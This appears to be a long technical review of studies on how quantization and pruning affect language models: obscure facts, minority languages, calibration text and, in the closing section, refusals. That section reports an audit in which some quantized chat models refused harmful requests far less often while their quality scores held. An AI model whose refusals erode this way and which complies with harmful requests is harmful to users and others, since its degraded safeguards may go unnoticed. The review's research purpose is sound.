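Chang and colleagues found something similar in web text. They measured how much quantization raised the loss on 10,000 documents. On documents that the original 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 predicted poorly, 3-bit quantization raised the loss by an average of 0.14 with one method and 0.30 with another. On those it predicted very well, the increases were 0.67 and 1.00. But text can be hard to predict without being rare in any useful sense. No model can predict a list of random serial numbers, so there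 is no such ability for quantization to damage. And a very predictable document may be one the model has memorized word for word.

### How normalization amplifies rounding errors

Different quantization methods tended to cause large errors on the same documents. Across 50 pairs of methods, the average correlation between their errors was 0.82. This suggests that something in the original model largely determines which documents are most affected, and Chang and colleagues traced it to the size of the model's internal activations.

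For each token, a language model keeps a running list of numbers, and every layer adds its results to that list. Before the list enters the next set of weights, a normalization step rescales it:

output*ᵢ* = *γᵢ* × *zᵢ* / RMS(*z*)

Here *zᵢ* is one number in the list, RMS(*z*) is the square root of the average of the squared numbers, and *γᵢ* is a multiplier that the model learned in training. The multipliers tend to be small where the largest outliers appear.

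In an invented example, the multipliers are 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, and quantization has rounded each of the next four weights up by 0.05.

| | Running list | RMS | After normalization | Error in the next result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outlier | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.155 |
| One outlier | 1, 1, 1, 9 | 4.6 | 0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.043 |

The list with the outlier starts with larger numbers, but normalization divides all of them by 4.6 and the small multiplier then shrinks the outlier to a tenth, so the list without an outlier comes out larger. Each rounding error gets multiplied by the number that enters the weight, so the same errors do 3.6 times as much damage to the list without an outlier. The result goes back into the running list, so the next layer starts from slightly wrong numbers and adds its own errors.

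The measurements fit this account. In the last layer, documents with smaller running values had larger errors after 3-bit quantization, with average correlations between −0.66 and −0.80 depending on the model. The documents with the largest errors also had fewer outliers.

On the worst-hit tenth of documents, one 3-bit method raised the perplexity of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 5.6 to 11.0. To find the source of the damage, Chang and colleagues copied values from the original model into the quantized one. They tested the gates, the parts of the feed-forward layers that control how much information passes through. Giving the gates in the upper half of the layers the original model's inputs lowered perplexity to 6.5, while restoring the gates' own weights to 16 bits lowered it only to 10.5. Most of the damage therefore came from errors that had built up in the values passed from layer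 to layer.

This mechanism explains why performance drops more on some inputs than on others, but it doesn't involve popularity. Chang and colleagues tested it on web text, not PopQA, so their results don't show whether questions about popular subjects produce smaller running values.

### Retention in the head and the tail

Chang and colleagues counted lost points. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) used retention instead. They applied 11 compression methods at various strengths to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and split PopQA into three equal groups by popularity: head, middle and tail. For each group they calculated a relative retention shift:

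shift = 100 × (retention in the group − retention overall)

If a model keeps 70% of its accuracy overall and 85% in the tail, the tail's shift is +15 percentage points. A positive shift means the group lost a smaller share of its accuracy than the model as a whole.

On PopQA, the tail had a higher retention than the head in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting. The size of the difference depended on the method:

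| Compression | Shift in the tail | Shift in the head |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization, three methods | Within 5.3 points of zero | Within 5.3 points of zero |
| Unstructured pruning of half the weights | +16.5 to +28.4 | −1.3 to −13.8 |
| N:M pruning | +22.7 to +39.5 | −3.6 to −14.4 |

N:M pruning keeps a fixed number of weights in every small block, such as two of every four, which makes the pruned model easier to speed up than ordinary unstructured pruning does. Removing whole layers could also produce wide gaps in retention between popular (head) and obscure (tail) facts. With one such method, the gap peaked when 10–15% of layers were removed, and retention was then up to 42 to 53 points higher for tail facts than for head facts, depending on the model.

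A fourth quantization method, AQLM, didn't fit the pattern at 4 bits, where the shift for Llama's tail was +22 points. But AQLM also made Llama lose more of its correct answers at 3 bits (73%) than at 2 bits (59%), so something other than the number of bits seems to have affected the results.

The tail's shifts are larger than the head's partly for arithmetic reasons. Because the three groups are the same size, overall retention is an average of the groups' retentions, weighted by their original accuracies. If *H*, *M* and *T* are those accuracies, then

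*H* × (head shift) + *M* × (middle shift) + *T* × (tail shift) = 0

Llama originally answered 26% of PopQA questions correctly. Its accuracy was about 30 points higher in the head than in the other two groups, which implies roughly 46% in the head and 16% in each of the others. The head accounted for about three fifths of the correct answers, so overall retention mostly reflects the head. If the middle has no shift, a tail shift of +30 points corresponds to a head shift of only about −10 points.

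Wu and colleagues repeated the test on Head-to-Tail, a set of about 18,000 questions on films, books, academic research and general knowledge. The tail still had higher retention than the head in 82 of the 105 settings, but the differences were usually smaller, and the head fell below the overall figure in only 49. All 105 settings use the same three models and the same questions, so they provide less evidence than 105 independent tests would.

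### Obscure tiers in a quantized model

In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, Migdał reached the opposite conclusion using Li's seven tiers of factual questions. He tested 55 quantized versions of Qwen3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and found that accuracy fell first on the most obscure tiers.

The post gives the losses in each tier only as a chart, but it lists the original model's scores. With 200 questions per tier, these correspond to the following numbers of correct answers:

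| Tier | Original score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 199 |
| 2 | 97.5% | 195 |
| 3 | 78.5% | 157 |
| 4 | 38% | 76 |
| 5 | 10% | 20 |
| 6 | 3% | 6 |
| 7 | 4% | 8 |

The top two tiers provide little evidence because the original model answered only 14 of their 400 questions correctly. Losing two correct answers in tier 6, for example, would cut its retention to 67%. The useful comparison is between the first two tiers and tiers 3 to 5.

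Li's sorting rule also causes a problem here, because tier 4 consists of questions that a 32-billion-parameter model got wrong. A 27-billion-parameter model that gets one of them right may do so only narrowly, so small rounding errors could change its answer. The model might therefore lose these correct answers first even if popularity had no effect of its own.

Migdał's results show a clear difference between quantizing a model and training a smaller one. The original model uses 16 bits per weight and takes up about 54 gigabytes. Quantized versions larger than 20 gigabytes, which use at least 5 bits per weight, showed no measurable drop in score. Across separately trained models, scores fall by about 16 points for each tenfold reduction in size, so going from 54 to 20 gigabytes would lower the score by about 7 points. Quantization did reduce scores at 3 bits per weight, and more steeply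 at 2.

Migdał suggests that mild quantization removes only unneeded precision, whereas heavier quantization damages the model blindly. Training a small model, by contrast, optimizes it for its training data. Low precision during training has a different effect. Lu and Zhang (2026) report in *What the Loss Curve Misses* that models trained with 4-bit arithmetic needed 1.3 to 1.5 times as many exposures to learn a fact.

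Like Wu and colleagues, Migdał found that 4-bit quantization changed little, except with AQLM. Their results differ for heavier compression, but the largest shifts that Wu and colleagues report come from pruning, which Migdał didn't test.

### Low starting scores

A model can't lose facts it never knew. This could explain the pattern that Chang and colleagues found, even if obscure facts are the most fragile. Here is an invented example:

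| Subjects | Originally known | Share of known facts lost | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 10% | 50% | 5 points |
| Fairly popular | 45% | 30% | 13.5 points |
| Famous | 80% | 5% | 4 points |

Scores fall by the most points for fairly popular subjects, as in the 3-bit Mistral model. But the model's score fell by half for obscure subjects and by only a twentieth for famous ones. Low starting scores can't explain Wu and colleagues' results in the same way, because retention already accounts for the starting score.

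A cleaner test follows only the items that the original model got right. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) did this for word meanings in *Saying, Not Knowing*. They asked 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters to define 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous", and repeated the test on versions quantized down to about 2.6 bits per weight. They measured rarity by how often each word appears in large collections of text, which probably tracks its frequency in training data more closely than page views do.

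Seven of the models had fewer than 2 billion parameters and a version at the lowest precision. In six of them, the rarer a word was, the more likely the model was to lose a definition it had originally got right:

| Model | Definitions lost, rarest third | Definitions lost, least rare third |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-700M | 58% | 34% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 57% | 37% |
| LFM2-1.2B | 51% | 21% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 67% | 48% |
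| Llama-3.2-1B | 73% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80% | 53% |

The seventh, Qwen2.5-0.5B, lost rare and less rare words about equally often. Singh and colleagues also tested 100 common words, and every model under 2 billion parameters lost a larger share of the rare definitions than of the common ones. Granite-4.0-H-1B, for example, lost 44% of its accuracy on rare words and 12% on common ones.

The small models could often still use the words they could no longer define, at least superficially. After quantization, Granite described "dirge" as an unrecognized word, possibly a misspelling of "dire". When prompted to include the word in a sentence, it wrote, "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". A user who checked only for fluency might not notice the loss.

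This is the best evidence here that compression itself can damage rare knowledge the most. However, the words differ in more than frequency, and the automatic scorer marked some wrong definitions as correct. Two language models also graded every definition, and their grades showed overall losses similar to the scorer's.

The effect was much weaker in larger models. Those with at least 7 billion parameters lost no more than 9% of their accuracy on rare words, even at the lowest precision. Singh and colleagues therefore see no conflict with Wu and colleagues, who tested models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. But model size is only a partial explanation, because the models Wu and colleagues tested were not always robust. GPTQ quantization to 3 bits made Llama lose 53% of the PopQA answers it had got right before, which was enough for a difference between popular and obscure subjects to be detectable.

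### Different measures of obscurity

Wu and colleagues used the same models and compression settings on both of their datasets. Obscure facts had an advantage over popular ones in nearly every case on PopQA but much less consistently on Head-to-Tail, so the choice of questions must affect the result.

The datasets define obscurity differently. PopQA uses page views, while Head-to-Tail uses page traffic, ratings or the number of recorded facts about a subject, depending on the topic. Li's tiers depend on which models could answer each question. None of these measures how often the particular fact appears in a model's training data.

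*ACE-Compression* (2026) reports a pattern closer to Migdał's. It compared compressed models on C-Eval, a test of broad subject knowledge, and RoleEval, which includes little-known facts about particular roles. Models usually kept a smaller share of their original score on RoleEval. The gap was modest after quantization and wider after pruning, whereas in Wu and colleagues' tests pruning tended to preserve obscure facts better than popular ones. But C-Eval and RoleEval may differ in difficulty and style as well as in how rare their facts are.

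### Lucky guesses

A model can sometimes answer correctly without knowing the fact. It might guess a village's country from the language of its name, or a person's occupation from the most common occupation in similar questions. Compression may leave this ability to guess intact while destroying the memory of the village or person. Since models know few obscure facts, correct guesses can make up a large part of their score on questions about them.

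Suppose compression reduces accuracy from 60% to 48% in the head and from 10% to 8.5% in the tail. Suppose also that guessing is worth 8 points in each group, both before and after compression. To correct for guessing, subtract those points from both scores:

corrected retention = (accuracy after − guesses) / (accuracy before − guesses)

| | Before | After | Raw retention | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
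| Head | 60% | 48% | 80% | 40/52 = 77% |
| Tail | 10% | 8.5% | 85% | 0.5/2 = 25% |

In the raw figures, the model appears to retain obscure facts slightly better than popular ones. After correcting for guessing, it has lost three quarters of the obscure facts it knew and less than a quarter of the popular ones. The order reverses even if guessing adds only 3 points.

The same correction could matter a lot for Wu and colleagues' results. Llama's original accuracy was, by rough estimate, 46% in the head and 16% in the tail. A compressed model that had lost every fact but still got 8% in each group by guessing would keep 50% of its score in the tail, 17% in the head and 31% overall. The tail's shift would be +19 points and the head's −13, not far from the shifts Wu and colleagues measured after N:M pruning. With one method of N:M pruning, Llama lost 65–72% of the PopQA answers it had previously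 got right, so its remaining accuracy was low enough for guesses to matter.

The 8% is invented, so this doesn't show that guessing caused the pattern. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues report how often models can guess PopQA answers, and neither corrects for guessing, so their results don't settle whether the tail's advantage is real.

There is some indirect evidence that answers other than retained ones matter. Retention counts questions that the compressed model newly gets right as well as those it still gets right:

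retention = 1 − (share of correct answers lost) + (newly correct answers / originally correct answers)

On Head-to-Tail, the tail had higher retention than the head in 82 of 105 settings, but the head lost a larger share of its correct answers in only 48. So in at least 34 settings, the tail's retention was higher only because of newly correct answers. Some of these may be facts that the original model had stored but failed to recall, and others may be lucky guesses. Both raise retention most where the original score was low.

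On PopQA, the head lost a larger share of its correct answers in 93 of the 105 settings, so newly correct answers can't be the whole explanation, though guessing still could be. If a model answers "politician" for every unfamiliar person, both before and after compression, it will keep getting the same politicians right, and none of those answers will count as lost.

Researchers could measure this by replacing the subject of each question with an invented name of a similar kind and checking how often the model still gives the original answer. A stricter test would drop every question the model can answer this way and keep only those it answered correctly in several wordings before compression. The share lost at each level of popularity would then reflect forgetting much more closely.

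### Weakened signals and broken models

Any such comparison also requires a model that still works. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* that quantized models fail in two ways. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly quantized with GPTQ, using simple factual prompts, such as asking for a country's capital.

In signal degradation, which was typical at 4 bits, the model still processes the question in roughly the normal way, but the signal for the right answer is weaker. Of the 7,777 prompts Llama got right at full precision, it got 2,116 wrong at 4 bits. In these cases, the right answer was usually still among its five most likely answers. That answer began to emerge in the middle and later layers, as in the original model, but more weakly, and another answer became more likely.

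Zhou and colleagues repaired many of these failures without retraining. Keeping Llama's first two layers at 8 bits restored 68% of the lost answers, and also amplifying the output of the layer where the model was most certain raised this to 75%. The same approach, adapted to each model, restored 64–81% in the other three. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose questions that one 4-bit version had got wrong, and almost any change would correct some of them by chance.

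In computation collapse, which occurred at 2 bits, the model never computes the right answer. That answer typically ranks in the thousands, and the model produces common words such as "the" instead. Quantizing only Llama's first layer to 2 bits reduced its accuracy from 100% to 65% on facts that had survived 4-bit quantization. Quantizing the first six layers reduced it to 2.5%, even though the later layers were still at full precision. The repairs that worked at 4 bits didn't help.

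Models collapse at different bit widths. At about 2.6 bits per weight, three of the models that Singh and colleagues tested, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, lost more than 97% of their accuracy on rare words, while most of the other models above 2 billion parameters lost less than 10%. One of those three also failed on common words. In Wu and colleagues' tests, quantizing Llama to 2 bits with GPTQ left it with about 1% accuracy on PopQA, and the gap between popular and obscure facts largely disappeared. Once a model has lost almost all its accuracy, its scores can't be used to tell which facts were more fragile.

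Under signal degradation, the order of loss could depend on rarity if obscure facts do have smaller margins. Zhou and colleagues didn't sort their questions by popularity, so they can't say whether the lost facts tended to be obscure. Their data could be used to check this by comparing the popularity of the 2,116 facts that Llama lost at 4 bits with that of the 5,661 it kept, and measuring how far ahead each right answer was before quantization.

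## Minority languages in quantized models

Languages are easier than individual facts to rank by frequency in training data, because page views are a poor guide to how often a particular fact appears. In the Wikipedia text used to train mBERT, an early multilingual model, Javanese, Burmese and Yoruba each make up about 0.05% of the tokens, while 24 languages with more data average 2.93%. That gap is so large that a rough estimate of frequency is enough to separate the two groups. But languages with little data often also use a different script from English, and tokenizers tend to handle them badly, so rarity isn't the only thing that could make them vulnerable to quantization.

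### Pruning during training

In *The Low-Resource Double Bind* (2021), Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker trained small models to translate from English into Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa or German, and removed 50–98% of the weights during training. The text came from religious magazines, with 1.9 million sentence pairs for German and 212,000 for Hausa. In a second round, they used 200,000 pairs for every language. With 50–80% of the weights removed, the models kept at least 95% of their BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

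One test set contained the most frequent sentences in the magazines, and the other was a random sample of the rest. At 90% sparsity and above, the models kept a smaller share of their score on the random set than on the frequent one, as the long-tail theories predict. The German results follow this pattern less clearly. In the table below, a sentence is typical if its words are common in the training text.

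| German sentences | Unpruned | 90% pruned | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, least typical | 62.0 | 24.9 | 40% |
| Training text, most typical | 78.9 | 28.6 | 36% |
| Frequent test set, least typical | 31.4 | 29.5 | 94% |
| Frequent test set, most typical | 48.6 | 48.1 | 99% |
| Random test set, least typical | 22.4 | 23.1 | 103% |
| Random test set, most typical | 25.5 | 24.9 | 98% |

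Pruning lowered the score on the least typical training sentences from 62 to 25 and on the most typical ones from 79 to 29, so the pruned model had memorized much less of both. Ahia and colleagues emphasize the first drop, which they take as evidence that spare capacity goes into memorizing atypical examples. On new sentences the losses were small, and scores on the least typical ones were worse in one test set and better in the other.

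Human raters did not clearly prefer either the pruned or the unpruned models' translations in any of the four languages. When training data were scarce, the 90% pruned models did better than the unpruned ones on text from other sources, such as software manuals. The experiment tested rare sentences, and it provides little evidence about rare languages because each model translated into only one language, so the languages never shared a model's capacity.

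In *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models*, Ogueji, Ahia and colleagues (2022) trained a single mBERT model to pick out the names of people, places and organizations in 40 languages, pruning it as it trained. Each language had between 100 and 20,000 example sentences. At 50–70% sparsity, scores improved slightly for 26 of the 40 languages, including all three that had only 100 sentences (Javanese, Burmese and Yoruba). But at higher sparsity, the languages with the least data lost the most, both in points and as a share of their original score.

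The early improvement may come from less overfitting. When the researchers replaced the names in the test sentences with other names of the same type, the unpruned model's score dropped almost to zero, while moderately pruned models scored almost as well as before. The image classifiers that pruning kept from fitting wrong labels may have improved for a similar reason.

In both studies, the models could adapt through training as weights were removed, so the results combine the effects of limited learning with damage from the removal. Ogueji and colleagues mention a study by Mohammadshahi and colleagues that compressed a multilingual translation model without further training. There too, performance fell sharply in under-represented languages, but it improved in some languages with a medium amount of data.

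### Quantization in ten languages

The largest study of finished models is *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* by Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024). They quantized Command R+ (103 billion parameters), Command R (35 billion) and two sizes of Aya 23 (35 and 8 billion). The Aya models cover 23 languages, though most of the detailed comparisons use ten. The automatic tests included exam questions, school maths, translation, and a check of whether the model replies in the language the user wants.

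Average scores outside English barely moved at 8 bits. At 4 bits they fell by 0.9% of their original value in the 103-billion-parameter model with the better of two methods, and by 2.5% with the cruder one. In the 8-billion-parameter model they fell by 3.7%. Maths scores fell most. In the 35-billion-parameter Command model they dropped by 13.1% on average outside English and by 17.3% in Chinese, but by only 2.2% in English. In the 103-billion-parameter model, the same method lowered maths scores slightly more in English (4.4%) than in the other languages (3.0%).

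The models generally lost more performance in languages with non-Latin scripts than in those written in the Latin alphabet. With the cruder 4-bit method, the 103-billion-parameter model lost 1.9% in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and 0.7% in five European languages. The smallest model lost 3.7% and 3.0%, respectively.

Losses also tracked the amount of data. Cohere, which built the models, hasn't released their training mix, so the researchers used the size of each language's section in mC4, a public collection of web text. Across nine languages, section size explained 24% of the variation in losses at 8 bits and 63% with the cruder 4-bit method. Script could also explain this pattern, because the three languages with the smallest sections, Korean, Chinese and Arabic, all use non-Latin scripts. Japanese and Italian are a better comparison because they differ in script but have similar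 amounts of data, 164 and 162 gigabytes. In the 103-billion-parameter model, Japanese lost 1.4% and Italian 1.2%, which fits the data explanation. In the 35-billion-parameter Command model at 4 bits, however, Japanese lost 2.3% and Italian 0.1%. One pair of languages isn't enough to separate the two explanations, and mC4 may be a poor proxy for the real training data.

Quantization occasionally helped. One 8-bit version of the 35-billion-parameter Command model improved by 1.3% on average across the nine languages, mainly because it was better at replying in the language requested.

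### What human raters noticed

Marchisio and colleagues also showed native-level speakers 150 difficult prompts, each with one answer from the original 103-billion-parameter model and one from a quantized version, and asked which answer was better. The table gives the results for the better 4-bit method. The automatic averages cover slightly different tests for English and Korean.

| Language | Change in automatic scores | Change according to raters | Quantized model's win rate |
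|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.3% | −16.6% | 41.7% |
| Japanese | −1.7% | −16.0% | 42.0% |
| English | −2.0% | −7.4% | 46.3% |
| Spanish | −0.5% | −4.6% | 47.7% |
| Korean | −0.6% | −4.6% | 47.7% |

Marchisio and colleagues conclude that automatic metrics severely underestimate the damage, but the two columns of changes measure different things. The raters' figure is the win rate's distance from 50%, divided by 50%, so −16% means that the quantized model won 42% of the comparisons, not that its answers were 16% worse. If the quantized model's answers were always slightly worse and raters always noticed, the figure would be −100%.

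With 150 prompts, the standard error on a win rate is about 4 percentage points. The French and Japanese results are about two standard errors below an even split, and the other three could be due to chance. Still, all five are below an even split, so the raters probably noticed something the tests missed.

The losses that human raters noticed don't follow a language's script or rarity. On the difficult prompts, the average change was −10.6% for French and Spanish and −10.3% for Japanese and Korean. On an easier set of prompts, Japanese raters slightly preferred the quantized model. When GPT-4 replaced the human raters and judged the cruder 4-bit version, French and Spanish came out worse than Japanese and Korean, while a separate scoring model gave the opposite order. The evidence that quantization does more harm to languages with non-Latin scripts therefore rests on the automatic tests.

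Raters can also notice differences that an exam can't measure. *An AI-Based Adaptive Learning Platform for Multilingual and Low-Resource Educational Contexts* (Everistus, 2026) compared a model's Nigerian Pidgin at three levels of precision. The 4-bit version often sounded like a word-for-word translation from English, while the 8-bit version used more natural expressions.

### A null result at 70 billion parameters

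Marchisio and colleagues' main comparison includes no minority languages in the usual sense. Norwegian comes closer to being one, since it made up roughly 0.03% of Llama 2's training data and Llama 3.3 doesn't officially support it. In *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) compressed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 from 131 gigabytes to 38, 29 and 23, or roughly 4.6, 3.5 and 2.8 bits per weight. At each size they made three versions, calibrated on English, Norwegian or Malayalam text, and tested them on English questions and Norwegian translations of those questions.

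Accuracy declined slightly with each step, and the language of the calibration text made no significant difference. But the test doesn't fully support the paper's title. The p-values compare versions calibrated in different languages with each other, so they don't show whether accuracy fell more in Norwegian than in English relative to the original model.

The test could also have missed a modest effect. If a model gets 80% of 2,000 questions right, the sampling error on its score is about 0.9 percentage points. Under the researchers' method, two versions' scores would have to differ by about 1.8 points to count as significantly different, or 2.6 after their correction for twelve comparisons. The gap between scripts in Marchisio and colleagues' largest model would be about one point on this scale.

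Norwegian is also an easy case in some respects, since it uses the Latin alphabet and is closely related to English. The multiple-choice test accepted only valid options as answers, so a model that had started to ramble would have looked better than it was. No human raters judged the output, which Borgersen and Goodwin acknowledge could have hidden a loss of natural phrasing.

Even so, the study's results make it unlikely that the model's Norwegian collapsed when compression reduced the model to less than a fifth of its size. A test of 2,000 questions was large enough to detect such a loss. Norwegian made up a tiny share of the training data, but a model of this size may have enough spare capacity to retain it.

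### What the calibration text leaves out

Marchisio and colleagues calibrated their Command models on 128 English samples, a common practice. This could harm other languages regardless of how often they appeared in training. GPTQ, the method they used for the better 4-bit versions, adjusts weights to compensate for earlier rounding errors, but it corrects only errors that affect a layer's output on the calibration samples.

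Suppose a neuron has two input weights, 0.24 and 0.32, and quantization must change each to a multiple of 0.1. English text activates both inputs with a strength of 1, and Hausa text activates only the second. With the original weights, the neuron outputs 0.56 for English and 0.32 for Hausa.

| Method | Weights after rounding | Error on English | Error on Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding, no sample | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
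| GPTQ, English sample | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| GPTQ, half English and half Hausa | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

With the English sample, rounding the first weight from 0.24 down to 0.2 leaves the output 0.04 too low. GPTQ compensates by raising the second weight from 0.32 to 0.36, which then rounds up to 0.4. This slightly reduces the error on English but quadruples it on Hausa. With a mixed sample, the best compromise is to add only 0.02 to the second weight, and the resulting 0.34 rounds down to 0.3.

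Something similar happens in real models. Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026), in *Calibrating Beyond English*, quantized Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to 4 bits and varied the language of the sample while keeping its size fixed. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles in English, French, Chinese and seven African languages. These are some of the results for Llama (lower is better):

| Version | English | Swahili | Hausa | Average of ten languages |
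|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.3 | 6.5 | 11.0 | 15.8 |
| Plain 4-bit rounding | 8.3 | 7.8 | 15.7 | 19.6 |
| GPTQ, English sample | 8.3 | 8.7 | 19.0 | 21.6 |
| GPTQ, equal mix of ten languages | 8.2 | 7.2 | 14.3 | 18.1 |
| AWQ, English sample | 7.7 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 14.9 |
| AWQ, equal mix of ten languages | 7.7 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 14.7 |

GPTQ with an English sample did worse on Hausa than plain rounding, which uses no sample. It raised Hausa's perplexity by 73%, compared with 42% for plain rounding and 30% for GPTQ with the balanced mix. English perplexity rose by 12–14% in all three cases, so giving nine tenths of the balanced sample to other languages did not noticeably hurt English.

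The choice of sample therefore accounts for much of the damage to Hausa, but not all of it. Hausa still lost more than English when the two languages had equal shares of the sample, and when no sample was used. Rarity or tokenization could explain the rest.

AWQ, the other method, was much less sensitive to the choice of sample. It protects the weights whose inputs are largest on the sample, and the same inputs were largest in every language. However, the AWQ model appears to predict Swahili and Hausa better than the original does, and its perplexity in Zulu is 24% lower. Quantization is unlikely to have caused these improvements, so the original's scores may come from a slightly different test. If so, the percentages above are also unreliable, though the comparison between GPTQ samples would still hold.

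A calibration sample in the language being tested doesn't always help. GPTQ did worse with a Swahili sample than with an English one on all ten languages, including Swahili (9.6 against 8.7). Chimoto and colleagues suggest that the Swahili sample produced an unusually narrow range of values inside the model, so GPTQ wasn't calibrated for larger ones.

Accuracy improved less than perplexity. On multilingual exam questions, the balanced mix scored 50.2% and the English sample 48.9%, each with an uncertainty of about one point.

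Whoever chooses the calibration sample for compressing a model can determine, often without meaning to, which languages the model handles worse afterwards. Compression could also damage a common behaviour if the sample omits it, or preserve a rare one if the sample includes it.

### Perplexity and accuracy in small models

The largest differences between languages come from small models at 3 bits. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) applied GPTQ with an English calibration sample to two models with 3 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5, perplexity rose to 1.35 times its original value in English, 1.64 times in French, 3.49 times in Korean and 4.37 times in Arabic.

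Accuracy on exam questions also suffered more in Korean. The questions have four options, so guessing gets a quarter of them right. Above that level, the model kept 42% of its accuracy in English and only 12% in Korean. Raw accuracy fell by similar amounts, 22.9 points in English (from 64.7% to 41.8%) and 21.9 in Korean (from 50.0% to 28.1%), but Korean started closer to the level of guessing.

Thomas then added a small correction for each language, equal to 0.12% of the model's parameters and trained on 256 samples of text. In Qwen2.5, this reversed 70–79% of the rise in perplexity in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean, but recovered only 28% of the accuracy lost outside English. A model can therefore get much better at predicting text in a language without regaining most of its lost accuracy.

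### Script and tokenization

To remove the effect of calibration text, Soualhi (2026, *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*) used a 4-bit method that needs none. Soualhi tested small versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, mainly on ten-option exam questions in eight languages. The table shows six of these languages, with retention corrected for the 10% of questions that guessing would get right.

| Language | Script | Gemma 4 E4B | Corrected retention | Qwen 3.5 4B | Corrected retention |
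|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 65.5% → 61.2% | 92% | 66.0% → 66.2% | 100% |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 58.5% → 52.9% | 88% | 61.2% → 62.8% | 103% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 56.8% → 52.9% | 92% | 3.6% → 1.5% | – |
| Arabic | Arabic | 48.6% → 37.2% | 70% | 55.4% → 52.7% | 94% |
| Swahili | Latin | 49.2% → 42.0% | 82% | 29.9% → 23.0% | 65% |
| Yoruba | Latin | 23.0% → 18.2% | 63% | 3.6% → 2.4% | – |

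Script doesn't explain these results well. Swahili and Yoruba use the Latin alphabet, yet in Gemma both kept less of their performance than English or Hindi did. Swahili was also the worst affected of the languages Qwen could handle before quantization. These results fit the idea that languages with little training data are more fragile, and the quantization used no calibration text. Arabic is an exception, with a large loss in Gemma and a small one in Qwen.

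Before quantization, Qwen already scored only 3.6% in Hindi and Yoruba, well below chance, apparently because it was failing to give valid answers. Soualhi describes the results as a collapse, but quantization could not have lowered the score much further.

Tokenization is harder to rule out as a cause. *Tokka-Bench* (2026), a comparison of tokenizers, reports about 1.3 tokens per English word with a modern tokenizer and 7.5 per Hindi word with GPT-2's. If rounding the weights causes a mistake on one token in 100, a one-token word is correct 99% of the time and a seven-token word 93% of the time. A language whose words are split into more tokens could therefore lose more accuracy even if the model had learned it just as securely.

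This can't fully explain the results on Soualhi's exam questions, because each answer is a single token. Fragmented words might still make the questions harder for the model to process. Soualhi blames fragmentation for a drop in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen's Russian score from 23.6% to 7.5%, but the 4-billion-parameter version's score did not fall, even though it presumably splits Russian words in the same way.

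With enough languages, statistics can separate the effect of splitting a language into more tokens from the effect of its having less web text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) did this for a different question, how strong a model's internal "assistant" pattern is in 30 languages. The pattern was weaker in languages that break into more tokens, but that link disappeared after controlling for each language's share of web text. Marchisio and colleagues studied nine languages, which is too few for this kind of analysis.

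Developers can also give less common languages and scripts extra weight when they design the tokenizer and choose the training text. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3.35-billion-parameter model for 70 languages built this way. The model translated better than the slightly larger Gemma 3 4B in 46 of 55 languages. How well a small model learns a minority language therefore depends partly on these choices, as well as on its size. Quantizing Tiny Aya without calibration text would show whether languages that were treated evenly in training also lose similar amounts of quality.

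### Models for a single language

Some models keep most of their performance in languages with little data after compression. *Soro* (2026) reports that a model adapted to Tajik showed almost no loss at 8 bits and kept most of the improvement from its extra Tajik training at 4 bits. *Offline AI Modules* (2026) reports that models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, meant for use in African languages, kept their accuracy at just under 5 bits per weight.

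*Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin, 2026) found little change in 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, apart from a 2.5-point drop for Llama on one exam. But an 8-bit version of GPT-OSS 20B fell from 44% to 19% on common-sense questions with five options, which is no better than guessing. The researchers didn't run the same test in English, so this drop may not be specific to Bangla. The 8-bit GPT-OSS also came from a separately named release, so it may differ from the original in more than the precision of its weights.

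## Refusals in quantized chat models

Chat models learn most of their refusals in post-training, and most users never trigger one. If compression erased rarely used behaviours first, a compressed model would start complying with harmful requests while its everyday answers stayed about as good. Kadadekar looked for this pattern in 51 versions of six small models. One of the six, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, kept its quality score at 4 bits but refused less often.

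### An audit of 51 versions

The largest models in the audit have about 7 billion parameters. Forty of the versions use GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, and range from the original 16 bits per weight down to about 2. The other eleven use AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. Kadadekar gave every version the same prompts and scored quality (similarity to reference answers, and coherence) and safety (refusals, resistance to prompts designed to get around refusals, truthfulness and social bias).

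In nine versions, the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while the quality score rose or fell by less than 2:

| Model | Version | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
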